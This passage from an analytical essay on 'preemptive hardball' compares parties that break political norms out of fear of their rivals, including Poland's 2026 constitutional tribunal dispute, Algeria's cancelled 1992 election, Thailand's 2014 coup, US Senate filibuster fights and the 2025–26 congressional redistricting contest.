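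In March 2026 the coalition began to fill vacancies on the Tribunal, and by September the Sejm had elected eight judges. President Nawrocki accepted the oaths of three, and the other five took theirs in parliament. The government argued that the president's role in receiving oaths was purely ceremonial and that the constitution did not require it. PiS argued that the constitution did require it and called the parliamentary oaths illegal. On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed the acting leadership on the ground that she had the longest judicial career, and suspended the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy. Nawrocki turned back from a state visit to Senegal and entered the Tribunal's building after midnight.

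The eight judges then held a general assembly, which needs two-thirds of the 15 members, or ten. Her supporters instead excluded the two suspended leaders and the last remaining understudy, which left 12 members and a quorum of exactly eight (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). That quorum depended on suspensions that one of the eight had just ordered. Late in November the new leadership suspended Święczkowski for 12 months. He rejected the decision as the work of "robed usurpers", according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026).

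Tusk's side has the better legal argument about how the dispute began, since the Tribunal itself ruled in 2015 that PiS had filled three seats unlawfully. Its methods are harder to tell apart from those of its opponents, and its use of the court may be too. After Nawrocki vetoed a return to Poland's earlier abortion law, Tusk said the Tribunal should take up the matter. Kataryna (2026), in *To bardzo zła informacja dla obywateli* ("This is very bad news for citizens"), a newspaper column of 4 December, argued that the government was treating the court as another legislature that could cancel vetoes. The judges had not yet ruled, so this was a prediction. A ruling against the government that installed them would be the best evidence that the restoration did more than transfer control of the court.

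### Algeria, 1991–92: cancelling the second round

The National Liberation Front (FLN) had ruled Algeria since independence in 1962 and had allowed other parties only since 1989. In the first round of parliamentary elections, on 26 December 1991, the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS) won 188 of the 231 seats decided. It needed 28 more for a majority in the 430-seat assembly, and the second round was three weeks away.

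The FLN was partly responsible for this landslide. An FLN parliament had chosen single-member districts, which reward the largest party, evidently expecting the FLN to be that party. The FIS took about 47 per cent of the valid vote and four-fifths of the seats decided, while the FLN got 15 seats for about 23 per cent. Under proportional rules the FIS would have needed allies to govern.

The army forced President Chadli Bendjedid to resign on 11 January 1992, and the next day a security council cancelled the second round. Generals and their civilian supporters argued that an Islamist victory would make these elections the last. They had some grounds for this, since Ali Belhadj, one of the party's two main leaders, had preached that democracy was contrary to Islam, though the other, Abassi Madani, was more accommodating. The best-known expression of the fear came that June, when the American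 diplomat Edward Djerejian said that the United States did not support "one person, one vote, one time". The generals' sincerity is hard to establish because they also had power and privileges to lose, and self-interest would have led them to the same decision as fear.

The new authorities banned the FIS and detained thousands of its members. Some of its supporters took up arms, as did more radical groups that had never trusted elections. The war that followed killed an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people.

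Nobody can know whether the FIS would have held another election. In 1995 it joined other opposition parties, including the FLN, in signing a platform that committed them all to alternation in power, but a banned party has every reason to sign such a document. A better argument against the coup is that the army could have waited. The president would have kept the power to dissolve the assembly, and the generals would still have commanded the troops if a FIS government had refused to face the voters. The generals' defenders could reply that a government can purge its officer corps. The dispute is then about how fast the FIS could have acted, and there is little evidence on that.

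### Thailand, 2013–14: an election the opposition expected to lose

Parties loyal to Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecoms billionaire and former prime minister, had won every Thai general election since 2001. The opposition Democrat Party had last won one in 1992. Large protests broke out in Bangkok in November 2013, when the government of Thaksin's sister, Yingluck, tried to pass an amnesty that would have let him return from exile without going to prison. The Senate rejected the bill, but the protests continued. Yingluck dissolved parliament and called an election for 2 February 2014.

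Protest leaders opposed an immediate election. Suthep Thaugsuban, a former Democrat deputy prime minister, demanded "reform before election" under an unelected people's council, arguing that Thaksin's money and patronage made fair elections impossible. Some of the protesters' fear was about entrenchment. The government had tried to make the Senate fully elected, which critics thought would give Thaksin's allies control of the only chamber they did not already hold, but the Constitutional Court had blocked the change. Mostly, though, the protesters faced a rival that kept winning because rural and northern voters liked its policies.

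The Democrats boycotted the election, and protesters kept candidates from registering and voters from reaching polling stations in parts of Bangkok and the south. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in March because voting had not taken place across the country on a single day, and it removed Yingluck from office in May. On 22 May the army commander, Prayut Chan-o-cha, seized power. The boycott and protests had helped bring about the kind of government their supporters had warned of, one that elections could not remove. Prayut governed for nine years, the last four after an election under a constitution that gave 250 senators, chosen by the junta, a vote on who became prime minister.

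Some evidence suggests that Thaksin's majority was not permanent. In 2023 his party came second to Move Forward, a newer party popular with young voters. It was the first time since 2001 that a party of his had failed to win the most seats. The election followed nine years of military-dominated rule, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the 2014 coup. Still, his voters were willing to leave him for a party they liked better, which the Democrats never became.

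### Frightened parties that held back

Parties that fear their opponents but lose and go quietly into opposition leave historians much less to study, so a list of dramatic preemptive actions will make fear look more dangerous than it usually is. When such an action succeeds, it also prevents the outcome that was feared. The fears of the Federalists and Civic Platform can be checked because both failed to keep their rivals from governing. The Algerian generals succeeded, so their fears can't be checked in the same way. A rival's later behavior is poor evidence of how it would have governed, because the action against it has changed it. The violence of Algerian Islamists after 1992 shows only how some of them behaved once the army had taken away their victory.

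Comparing parties that shared a fear but acted differently helps show whether the fear caused their actions. In Algeria the Socialist Forces Front, a secular party with much to fear from an Islamist state, brought a huge crowd onto the streets of Algiers on 2 January 1992 to oppose both a police state and a fundamentalist one. It wanted the second round of the election to go ahead. Its restraint may have reflected its position as well as its principles, since it had come second in seats and had no army.

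The Federalists are a closer comparison, because within a single week they both acted against Jefferson and held back. Adams signed the Judiciary Act on 13 February. Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, had tied in the electoral vote, so the House had to choose between them, and Federalists there could still prevent a decision. Some wanted to prolong the deadlock past 4 March and put one of their own in charge. After 35 ballots James Bayard, Delaware's only representative, gave way, and on 17 February he and a few other Federalists abstained and let Jefferson win. Bayard wrote afterwards that he had not been willing to risk the Constitution. Republican governors had been readying their militias, and a go-between had passed on assurances about Jefferson's intentions, though Jefferson denied making any bargain. The likely consequences of each act explain better than the degree of fear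 why Federalists packed the lower courts but did not keep Jefferson from the presidency.

Britain in 1945 is a case of forbearance that lasted. In an election broadcast that June, Winston Churchill said that a socialist government would need "some form of Gestapo" and would concentrate all power in the party and its leaders. Labour won by a landslide. The Conservatives still had an overwhelming majority in the House of Lords, which could delay most bills for two years, but their leader there, Viscount Cranborne, persuaded them not to vote down measures that Labour had promised in its manifesto. Labour then cut the Lords' delaying power to one year, over the peers' objections. The Conservatives returned to office in 1951, with more seats than Labour but fewer votes. Churchill's warning may have been only campaign talk, and peers who did not believe it would have found restraint easier. Obstruction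 would also have been risky, since a government with Labour's majority could have abolished the Lords' powers altogether.

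## The American record: the Supreme Court and the Senate filibuster

American senators often explain their decisions on the Senate floor, on television and in newspaper columns, so the fights over judges since 2001 have left a fuller record of stated reasons than most older cases. Senators who break with custom have mostly described doing so as retaliation for a past breach, but since 2016 they have more often cited a breach they expect.

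### Judges, 2003–2020

In 2003 Senate Democrats, then in the minority, began to filibuster President George W. Bush's nominees to the federal appeals courts. They filibustered ten in two years, although senators had rarely used the tactic against lower-court nominees. Democrats called the nominees too extreme for lifetime posts. They also said Republicans had already breached Senate norms when their majority let some 60 of Bill Clinton's judicial nominees lapse, many without a hearing.

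A private memo points to another reason for blocking a nominee in the best-known case, that of Miguel Estrada. Bush had nominated him to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., and he withdrew in 2003 after seven failed attempts to end debate. The staff memo, from November 2001, reached the press after Republican aides got into Democratic computer files. In it, an aide told Senator Richard Durbin that liberal groups considered Estrada especially dangerous because he was Latino, had a "minimal paper trail" and seemed to be in line for the Supreme Court. The memo is only indirect evidence of what the senators thought. Still, the groups feared a lawful promotion, so fear about the future can encourage hardball even when nobody expects the other side to break a norm.

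Republicans threatened to end judicial filibusters through the "nuclear option", a rule change by simple majority vote. In May 2005 seven senators from each party made a deal. The seven Democrats would filibuster judges only in "extraordinary circumstances", and the seven Republicans would not vote to change the rule. Neither party's leaders had the votes to act without these senators. The filibuster rule for judges lasted until 2013.

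By November 2013 the parties had changed places. Republicans were blocking three of President Obama's nominees to the same Washington court. They argued that it had too little work to need them and that Obama was trying to pack it, though he was filling existing vacancies. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, replied that half of all filibusters against nominees in the country's history had happened under Obama. He justified changing the rules as a response to what Republicans had done and were still doing. Democrats then ended the 60-vote requirement for nominees below the Supreme Court, by 52 votes to 48. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, told them that they might regret it "a lot sooner than you think".

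Republicans' refusal to consider Merrick Garland rested on the expectation that Democrats would have done the same. Justice Antonin Scalia died on 13 February 2016, leaving a vacancy that would decide the Court's majority. McConnell announced the same day that it should wait for a new president, so that voters could have a say. No recent Democratic majority had refused even to hear a Supreme Court nominee, so Republicans cited a June 1992 speech in which Joe Biden, then chairman of the Judiciary Committee, urged the first President Bush not to fill any vacancy that arose before the election. No vacancy arose, and Biden's defenders pointed out that he had spoken of waiting until after the election, not until the next presidency. Republicans had thus inferred what Democrats would do from a 24-year-old speech about a hypothetical vacancy.

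In April 2017 Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch, Trump's nominee for what many of them called a stolen seat, and Republicans ended the 60-vote requirement for Supreme Court nominees too. Democrats were responding to the treatment of Garland, and Republicans pointed to Reid's rule change. Republicans also had some evidence that Democrats would have done the same. In October 2016, when Hillary Clinton looked likely to become president, her running mate, Tim Kaine, predicted that Democrats would change the rule if Republicans blocked her nominees to the Court.

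Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died on 18 September 2020, and the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett on 26 October, eight days before the presidential election. McConnell argued that the Garland precedent did not apply because one party now held both the Senate and the presidency. In 2016 Lindsey Graham, who now chaired the Judiciary Committee, had invited people to use his words against him if a Republican president had such a vacancy in an election year. He now wrote to the committee's Democrats that events such as their treatment of Brett Kavanaugh had changed his view, and that he was certain they "would do the same" in his place.

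Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, warned that "nothing is off the table" if Republicans went ahead with Barrett's confirmation. Republicans confirmed her anyway, and Democrats did not carry out the threat when they held Congress and the presidency in 2021 and 2022. A group of Democrats proposed adding four seats to the Court in 2021, according to Talking Points Memo's *What Democrats Have, and Haven’t, Said About Supreme Court Reform*, but the bill never came to a vote. At least in the short run, Republicans were right to discount the threat.

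### Court expansion in 2026

Anger over Garland and Barrett is still part of the case for adding justices, but by 2026 its advocates were talking as much about the future. In the July article that warned of an "even more entrenched" conservative Court, Cohen imagined Democrats winning the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2028 and passing progressive laws, with the Court then acting as a "permanent veto". A retracted news report that Justice Samuel Alito, 76, was resigning had increased the worry, because Trump and a Republican Senate could still replace the older conservatives with young ones.

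Cohen also considered the objection that Republicans would retaliate by adding justices of their own. Cohen replied that Republicans were already abusing their powers, so fear of future abuse should not hold Democrats back. This does not fully answer the objection, since people who have broken several norms can still break another.

Democratic leaders were vaguer. Talking Points Memo reported their positions on 2 September. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "dramatic reform" and ruled nothing out, and Schumer called the matter a very big priority. Senator Adam Schiff wanted to make sure the Court did not remain "a partisan and retrograde institution". But James Clyburn endorsed 13 seats, the first member of the House leadership to do so.

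Republicans used such statements as evidence of what was coming. The Senate Republican Leader's office (2026) compiled quotations from Democratic candidates, including Chris Rabb, a congressional nominee who had written that it was "time to pack the court". The office also quoted a comment that the Democratic Socialists of America were making their threat to the constitutional order "part of their brand".

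The House vote of 2 September on fixing the Court at nine justices split largely along party lines, according to de Guzman (2026), in *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul*. The amendment, proposed by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, won a majority of 212 to 206 but fell 67 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. It would also have had to pass the Senate and be ratified by 38 states. The rule was formally neutral and would have bound Republicans too, but it would have shielded a six-to-three conservative majority from the quickest way of reversing it. People could see it as a safeguard or as entrenchment, depending on whether they feared court-packing or the present Court.

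After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms* (2026) suggested that they might now pursue the changes they had sought for years, after rulings on abortion, presidential power and voting rights (most recently *Louisiana v. Callais*). Trump's veto makes expanding the Court very unlikely before 2029, so advocates of expansion turned to the next presidential candidates. On 4 November *Democrats Need to Talk About Supreme Court Expansion Now* (2026), published by the progressive legal site Balls and Strikes, urged the party to spend two years building support for at least four new seats. It cited a 2024 estimate that Republicans would probably control the Court until at least 2065 unless Congress enlarged it, and called four decades "simply too long to wait". On 5 December Camp's *Million-Dollar Court-Packing Blitz*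 (2026) reported on an $8 million campaign, backed by a left-wing group, to push the 2028 Democratic contenders towards expansion.

With a public commitment of this kind, Republicans know two years in advance what to expect. They can do little about it, because an amendment would need Democratic votes, but the commitment could strengthen arguments for hardball elsewhere, including on the filibuster.

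### The filibuster as a test of preemptive reasoning

Neither party has abolished the filibuster for ordinary bills, so neither can justify abolishing it by saying the other side did so first. A party that ends it "before they do" is acting on a prediction about its opponent, which makes the legislative filibuster the clearest test of preemptive reasoning in the American record.

In May 2017 Trump urged the Senate to switch to 51 votes to pass health care and tax bills, adding, "Dems would do it, no doubt!" Democrats took control of the Senate in 2021 and did not abolish the filibuster. But in January 2022, Mesa recounts, 48 of them voted for a change that would have let opponents of voting rights legislation delay it only by talking. It failed because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, sided with Republicans. Trump's prediction was wrong, although most Democratic senators did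 want to weaken the rule.

Trump renewed his demand to abolish the filibuster in the autumn of 2025, when a spending dispute had shut down much of the federal government and abolition would have let Republicans reopen it alone. In 2026 his main reason became the SAVE America Act. In early February some Republicans tried to have the Senate enforce the rule differently so that the bill could pass, but the attempt failed within the week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Frustrations Spur New Attack on Chamber’s Signature Rule* (2026). On 22 March Trump wrote "Kill the Filibuster" in a post and declared that Republicans who voted against the bill would "never be elected again" (Michigan Public, 2026).

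*Donald Trump warnt* (2026), from the German newspaper Express, describes a post from around 19 June in which Trump predicted that he would be the last Republican president and that Democrats would destroy the country within minutes of taking office. Five days later he had a tense lunch with Republican senators, who had hoped to spend the summer promoting a rare bipartisan law. Roll Call's *No peace deal for Trump and GOP at Senate lunch* (2026) describes how his anger ended that plan.

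In his appeal of 21 September, he said that statehood for Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., would kill the party, and he closed with "THE END OF AMERICA!" Fox News, in the report that Goddard quotes, described this as a changed pitch, but the prediction was at least three months old.

Most Republican senators refused to abolish the filibuster, and they too feared the next Democratic majority. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) quotes a newspaper article of 30 July in which John Curtis of Utah wrote that a party that ended the filibuster "wouldn't be guaranteed survival" and that its agenda would be dead once the majority changed. Fahlberg's *Breaking the Filibuster* (2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reported that most of these senators feared a political backlash and damage to the Senate if they abolished the rule first.

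A November 2025 blog post, *Republicans Are Pushing Back on the Call to Nuke the Filibuster*, suggested a possible reason for the resistance that senators had not stated. If Democrats won the Senate and the presidency in 2028 and the filibuster was gone, they could admit Washington, D.C., and perhaps Puerto Rico as states by about March 2029. Trump later gave this same prospect as the reason to abolish the filibuster.

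The senators had the stronger argument. Abolishing the rule would not stop Democrats from using a simple majority later, so even if Republicans are confident that Democrats would abolish it, they have no reason to go first unless they can do something lasting before Democrats take power. Ordinary laws would not last, because the next majority could repeal them with 51 votes.

Trump's best reply was the SAVE America Act, which would require documentary proof of citizenship to register and photo identification to vote. Express reports that he claimed Republicans would succeed in the midterms only if it passed. If he was right about its effect, going first made sense. But critics warned that the bill would obstruct eligible voters who lacked the required documents, and a law that kept a party in power that way would be entrenchment.

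The few senators known to have changed their minds in Trump's favour cited the elections bill more than fear of Democrats. Mike Lee of Utah was one of 61 senators from both parties who signed a letter in 2017 asking McConnell to preserve the legislative filibuster, and he now leads the campaign to end it. John Cornyn of Texas came out for abolition in March, saying the elections bill mattered more.

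The weeks after the election tested the warning again. Republicans knew they would lose both chambers in January, so any who believed Trump's warning had one last chance to act. Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, found that they were confirming judges while the rest of their programme stalled. On 18 November House leaders cancelled a vote because 14 of their members were absent. Members who believed that their party would never win again would probably have attended, although Trump's veto made the danger less immediate. On 1 December Becker (2026), in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement*, mocked the Republican leader, John Thune, for pleading with Democrats to keep the filibuster. Republicans still chose restraint, even though their own leadership office had advertised the threat of court-packing,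 so fear of that threat was not enough to make them act first.

The 60-vote rule stands in early December 2026. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen, who had called the filibuster "anti-democratic". Schumer said only that the caucus would discuss the filibuster "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). Even Van Hollen wanted to seek Republican votes first and then ask how much obstruction would justify a change. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey warned that changing the rule could be "a double-edged sword", according to Mesa. The bipartisan package that needs 67 votes would keep the 60-vote threshold but cut the floor time allowed after a vote to end debate from 30 hours to 12.

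From January, Democrats could lose the votes of five of their 56 senators and still have the 51 they need to abolish the filibuster. If they keep it in 2027, that will be weak evidence of restraint, because Trump could veto whatever they passed without it. The choice would matter more in 2029 if they win the presidency and hold the Senate.

Republicans have some grounds for expecting Democrats to abolish the filibuster. In March 2024, Schumer said Democrats would have a better chance of doing so the following year, with Manchin and Sinema gone (The Washington Times, 2024). The Washington Examiner's *Retiring Senate Democrats open door to anti-filibuster successors* describes 2026 candidates who wanted to end the rule. One was Haley Stevens of Michigan, who lost her primary and whose campaign cited abortion rights and the minimum wage as reasons. Democrats may well end the filibuster because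 it blocks bills they want, rather than out of fear.

### What public statements can prove about motive

A public statement shows that an argument was in use by a certain date and that the speaker thought some audience would accept it. Comparing statements over time can also show that a speaker applied a principle inconsistently, as Graham did when he abandoned his 2016 rule in 2020. His reversal doesn't show that he was lying when he said Democrats would do the same, since he may have believed that and also wanted the seat. Even if he was sincere, the belief may not have motivated him, because a Republican with no fear of Democrats had reason enough to want a sixth conservative justice.

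In 2016 Republicans said that voters should decide who filled Scalia's seat. Days before the election, CNN obtained a recording in which Senator Richard Burr privately told volunteers that he would do all he could to keep the seat open for another four years if Clinton won. Giving voters a say was therefore not the whole reason for keeping the seat open, at least for Burr.

Roll Call reports that Senator Kevin Cramer complained last summer that 25 or 30 other Republicans opposed abolishing the filibuster but would not say so, which left the impression that only four or five did. They had good reason to keep quiet, because Trump was attacking those who spoke. Cornyn endorsed abolition in March while he was fighting a primary. Trump endorsed his opponent, Ken Paxton, and Cornyn lost. On 31 July, Cornyn posted a link to Curtis's defence of the filibuster, without comment. The timing suggests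 that the primary influenced his position in March, but he has not explained it.

Positions that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. The Republicans who signed the 2017 letter held the majority and were giving up the power to pass their own bills. Trump's conduct is harder to interpret. Willis reports that Trump's fixation on the filibuster contributed to his refusal to sign a bipartisan housing bill, which suggests that he badly wanted the rule gone. Yet Fahlberg found that the White House made only limited efforts to gauge senators' support and did not mount a full lobbying campaign. That seems half-hearted for a president who thought his party faced extinction, although he may have judged that he lacked the votes.

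Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, campaigned in 2022 on abolishing the filibuster. In July 2026 he wrote that he had been "horribly wrong" and called the filibuster a critical line of defence against Trump. Democrats were then in the minority, so the rule was helping them. His new view will do them little harm until they have a president who would sign their bills, in 2029 at the earliest.

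## The American record: the redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026

The fight over congressional maps, unlike the filibuster fight, went beyond threats. Between August 2025 and June 2026, eight Republican-led states adopted new maps meant to win the party more House seats. Democrats responded with a new map in California and tried to do the same in Virginia. The results of the November 2026 election can be compared with what each side had hoped for.

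### Texas and California

Planning for redistricting began before Donald Trump returned to office. James Blair, one of his political advisers, was in touch with the head of the National Republican Redistricting Trust, and in April 2025 he took the idea to Trump, who quickly agreed. Republicans had won the House by only 220 seats to 215. The National Democratic Redistricting Committee had been preparing for a Republican redistricting effort since the 2024 election because Republicans had drawn maps so aggressively after 2010.

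Governor Greg Abbott called a special session of the Texas legislature on 9 July 2025, officially in response to a Justice Department letter alleging that some existing districts were racially discriminatory. Trump gave a different reason that month, telling reporters, "Just a very simple redrawing, we pick up five seats," according to Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*. Democratic legislators left the state to deny the Texas House a quorum until the first session ended, but Abbott called a second and signed the map on 29 August.

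In November a federal court held that the map was an illegal racial gerrymander. Texas argued that it had sought party advantage, which federal courts do not restrict. On 4 December the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the state use the map. Texas's defence was hard to reconcile with the racial grounds on which Abbott had called the session, and suggests those grounds were a pretext.

California's Democrats could not pass a new map themselves, because an independent commission draws the state's districts. The legislature instead put a constitutional amendment, Proposition 50, to the voters. The amendment replaced the commission's map for three elections with one meant to yield five more Democratic seats, the same number that Republicans wanted from Texas. Voters approved it on 4 November 2025 by 64.4 per cent to 35.6. Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting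 battle?* (2026) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom presented the vote as a fight over fair elections and the future of democracy. Proposition 50 was much milder than a grim trigger, because it matched Texas's breach in size and had an end date.

### More redraws and a Supreme Court decision

Missouri's Republicans adopted a map on 28 September that reshaped a Democratic district in Kansas City. Opponents collected more than 300,000 signatures for a referendum. On 4 August 2026, a few hours before polls closed in the state's primary, the Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, announced that he would not put it on the ballot. Missouri's Supreme Court unanimously overruled him, and the US Supreme Court kept the old map in place for November.

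North Carolina's legislature followed on 22 October 2025 with a map meant to unseat one Democrat, Don Davis. The custom of redistricting once a decade was already weak there. Inside Elections' *A Detailed Analysis of North Carolina's New Congressional Map* notes that the state had drawn new districts for the elections of 2016, 2020, 2022 and 2024.

Ohio and Utah are poor examples of hardball, because state law required both to replace their maps. Ohio's old map had lacked bipartisan support, and a commission with members from both parties unanimously approved a new one that improved Republican chances in two seats. In Utah, a judge ruled that the legislature's map broke an anti-gerrymandering law that voters had passed, and imposed one with a safe Democratic seat around Salt Lake City.

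Virginia's Democrats announced their plan in late October, in retaliation for North Carolina's. Their constitutional amendment let the legislature redraw the map only if another state had done so first, and returned the power to a bipartisan commission after 2030. Voters approved it on 21 April 2026 by 51.6 per cent to 48.4. The Republican effort then looked like a failure. The next day, Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) cited ratings from a University of Virginia newsletter, with 217 districts at least leaning Democratic and 205 at least leaning Republican.

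Two court rulings reversed the position in under three weeks. The US Supreme Court had earlier read Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as requiring states, in some circumstances, to draw districts where minority voters form a majority. On 29 April, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, it held that Section 2 does not require this and struck down a Louisiana map with a second majority-Black district as an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Black voters in the South mostly support Democrats, so Republican legislatures could now gain seats by breaking up majority-Black districts. On 8 May, Virginia's Supreme Court voided the Democrats' amendment by four votes to three. The state constitution requires an election between the legislature's two votes on an amendment, and legislators had first passed this one after early voting in the 2025 election had begun.

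In January, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called a special session, citing the expected ruling in *Callais*, and he signed a new map on 4 May. Three days later, Tennessee split up its only Democratic district, in Memphis. Louisiana officials suspended a primary so that the legislature could draw a new map, although overseas voters had already received ballots. The Supreme Court lifted an order that had stopped Alabama from using its own map.

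| State | Map adopted | Seats sought | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 29 Aug 2025 | 5 Republican | Republicans won one target and lost two seats of their own |
| Missouri | 28 Sept 2025 | 1 Republican | Old map still in force; voters rejected the new one |
| North Carolina | 22 Oct 2025 | 1 Republican | Democrat kept the target; Republicans lost at least six other seats |
| Ohio | 31 Oct 2025 | 2 Republican | Democrats kept both targets and took three other seats |
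| California | 4 Nov 2025 | 5 Democratic | Democrats gained about five seats |
| Utah | 10 Nov 2025 | 1 Democratic | Democrats gained one seat |
| Virginia | 21 Apr 2026 | 4 Democratic | State court voided the amendment |
| Florida | 4 May 2026 | 4 Republican | Democrats kept all four targets |
| Tennessee | 7 May 2026 | 1 Republican | Republicans won the target and lost another seat |
| Louisiana | 29 May 2026 | 1 Republican | Runoff on 12 December |
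| Alabama | 2 June 2026 | 1 Republican | Democrat kept the target |

By early June, Republicans thought the new maps could bring them up to 16 more seats and Democrats up to six, according to Lieb (2026), in *Republicans won the redistricting battle*. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated that, to win the House, Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points under the old maps and 4.9 under the new ones. Helmke and Paine were partly right when they judged Democrats largely powerless to retaliate. California matched Texas seat for seat, but elsewhere commissions, courts and reluctant legislators left Democrats with much less room to respond.

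### Where legislators held back

Indiana's Republicans had as much reason to fear a Democratic U.S. House as those in Texas. Vice President JD Vance came to Indianapolis to argue for a map targeting both of the state's Democratic seats, and the state House passed it on 5 December 2025. Six days later the state Senate rejected it 31 to 19, with 21 of the 40 Republicans joining all ten Democrats. Trump had promised to back primary challengers against Republicans who opposed the map and, according to Brookings, had threatened the state's federal funding. Some senators also received bomb threats and hoax calls that sent police to their homes.

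Several opponents of the new map said their constituents did not want it, and some resented the pressure from Washington. Their position as state senators probably also made restraint easier. Control of the US House matters a great deal to a president, but a state senator keeps the same job and powers whichever party holds it.

The Republicans who opposed Indiana's map may also have doubted that it would gain seats safely. Rodden's *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* describes how Republican supporters of redistricting in Florida, Missouri, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas won over their party by assuring colleagues that they could gain safe seats without extra risk. Indiana's map would have split Indianapolis among four districts, each relying on surrounding Republican voters to outnumber the city's Democrats. The vote alone can't show which consideration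 weighed most. Opposing the map did have political consequences, as five of the seven Republican opponents who sought renomination in 2026 lost.

The election later made rejecting the map look prudent. Decision Desk HQ, an election forecasting firm, estimated from the statewide results that Democrats would have won at least seven of Indiana's nine seats under the rejected map, compared with the three they won under the old one.

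In South Carolina and Maryland, too, new maps passed the lower house and died in the state Senate. Kansas Republicans lacked the votes to override a Democratic governor, and Democrats in Illinois rebuffed their national leaders. Maryland's Senate president, Bill Ferguson, a Democrat, had warned that a redraw could lead a court to throw out the existing map, which already gave his party seven of the eight seats. He became willing to discuss a redraw after *Callais*, once Republicans had gone further, which is consistent with a strategy of retaliation. In August 2026 the legislature put an amendment on the ballot, and about 60 per cent of voters approved it.

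Georgia offers the closest parallel to the Federalists in 1801 and Civic Platform in 2015, although in Georgia the outgoing side held back. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, had called a redistricting session for July 2026, but the speaker of the state House cancelled the plan hours before the session began, citing a continuing lawsuit over an earlier map. In November a Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, won the governorship. Kemp could still lawfully have recalled the legislature to redraw the map in the weeks before she took office, but he declined. Republicans had just seen new maps fail in other states, so he may have thought there was little to gain.

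### A rival's act or a feared loss

Democrats in California, Virginia and Maryland all cited earlier Republican actions. Texas enacted its map more than two months before Californians voted, and Virginia's amendment allowed a redraw only if another state had redrawn its map first. The Democrats were retaliating, though they may also have had other motives.

Republican justifications are harder to sort. North Carolina's legislative leaders said openly that they were adding a Republican seat to protect Trump's agenda. Cameron reports that the White House and party leaders spoke of redistricting as a hedge against a Democratic wave. Other official reasons did not include a rival's actions or a feared defeat. Evan Power, who chairs Florida's Republican Party, cited population changes since 2020 and a census undercount. *Callais* allowed legislators in Tennessee and Alabama to redraw their maps,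 but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Only Louisiana, whose map the Court had struck down, needed a new one because of the ruling.

I doubt very much of this was preemptive hardball in the strict sense.

The Republicans behind the Texas plan feared losing an ordinary election. The plan did not depend on a prediction that Democrats would redraw first, and Democrats had no comparable plan under way. The president's party had lost House seats in every midterm for two decades, as Lieb notes. The fear was well founded and probably sincere, but it was not fear of a permanent majority, since voters could have handed the chamber back in 2028. A narrow majority can apparently be reason enough to break the custom against mid-decade redistricting. Brookings finds that mid-decade redraws have been most common when majorities are thin and change hands often. Ohio, for example, redrew its districts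 seven times between 1878 and 1892.

Fear of lasting exclusion from power was more prominent among Democrats, in Newsom's language about the future of democracy. That fear may have helped win votes for Proposition 50, but Texas's redistricting is enough to explain why Democrats proposed the measure.

### The result in November

Democrats won at least 257 House seats, their highest total since 2008, according to *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich's 2026 analysis for the election news site Votebeat. Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026) quotes a CNN count in which Republicans won only two of the 15 districts they had redrawn in their own favor. The count excludes the district Republicans targeted in Missouri because the state's new map never took effect.

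The two gains were the 32nd district in Texas and the 9th in Tennessee (Nichols 2026, *The fatal assumption behind Republicans' redistricting strategy*). A third is still possible in Louisiana's 6th district, which holds its runoff on 12 December. The Democrat, Chauna Banks, led the Republican, Blake Miguez, by 665 votes in the first round, but Miguez is the strong favourite, according to LaRose (2026, *Banks, Miguez to meet in 6th District runoff*). Outside Republican groups are nonetheless spending heavily on the race (Political Wire 2026, *GOP Sweats Midterm Repeat in Louisiana Runoff*).

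The mapmakers had assumed that the voters of 2026 would behave like those of 2024. The Associated Press's *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026) estimates that Trump would have carried all but one of the redrawn districts in 2024 with more than 54 per cent of the vote. In the 34th district of Texas, the new map raised Trump's 2024 margin from four points to ten, but the Democrat, Vicente Gonzalez, still won by nearly 16. The Texas map depended on Hispanic voters, who had moved away from the Republicans. Justin Levitt, a law professor who studies redistricting, thought some of the mapmakers had probably been overconfident.

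### Did the plan backfire?

A gerrymander that loses seats for the party that drew it is called a "dummymander". It happens when mapmakers spread their party's voters over too many districts, so that the party loses all of them in a bad year. CNN's Aaron Blake concluded that Republicans had made this mistake and that the plan as a whole had lost them seats. Rakich, however, found that Republicans had won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) similarly found that the effort backfired only in North Carolina, "if only barely", and elsewhere helped Republicans or made no difference.

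Working out who would have won under the old lines takes some assumptions. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, sets out a simple method, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute while states were still counting votes:

1. Take each new district's 2026 House margin and compare it with Trump's 2024 margin in the same territory. The difference is that district's swing.
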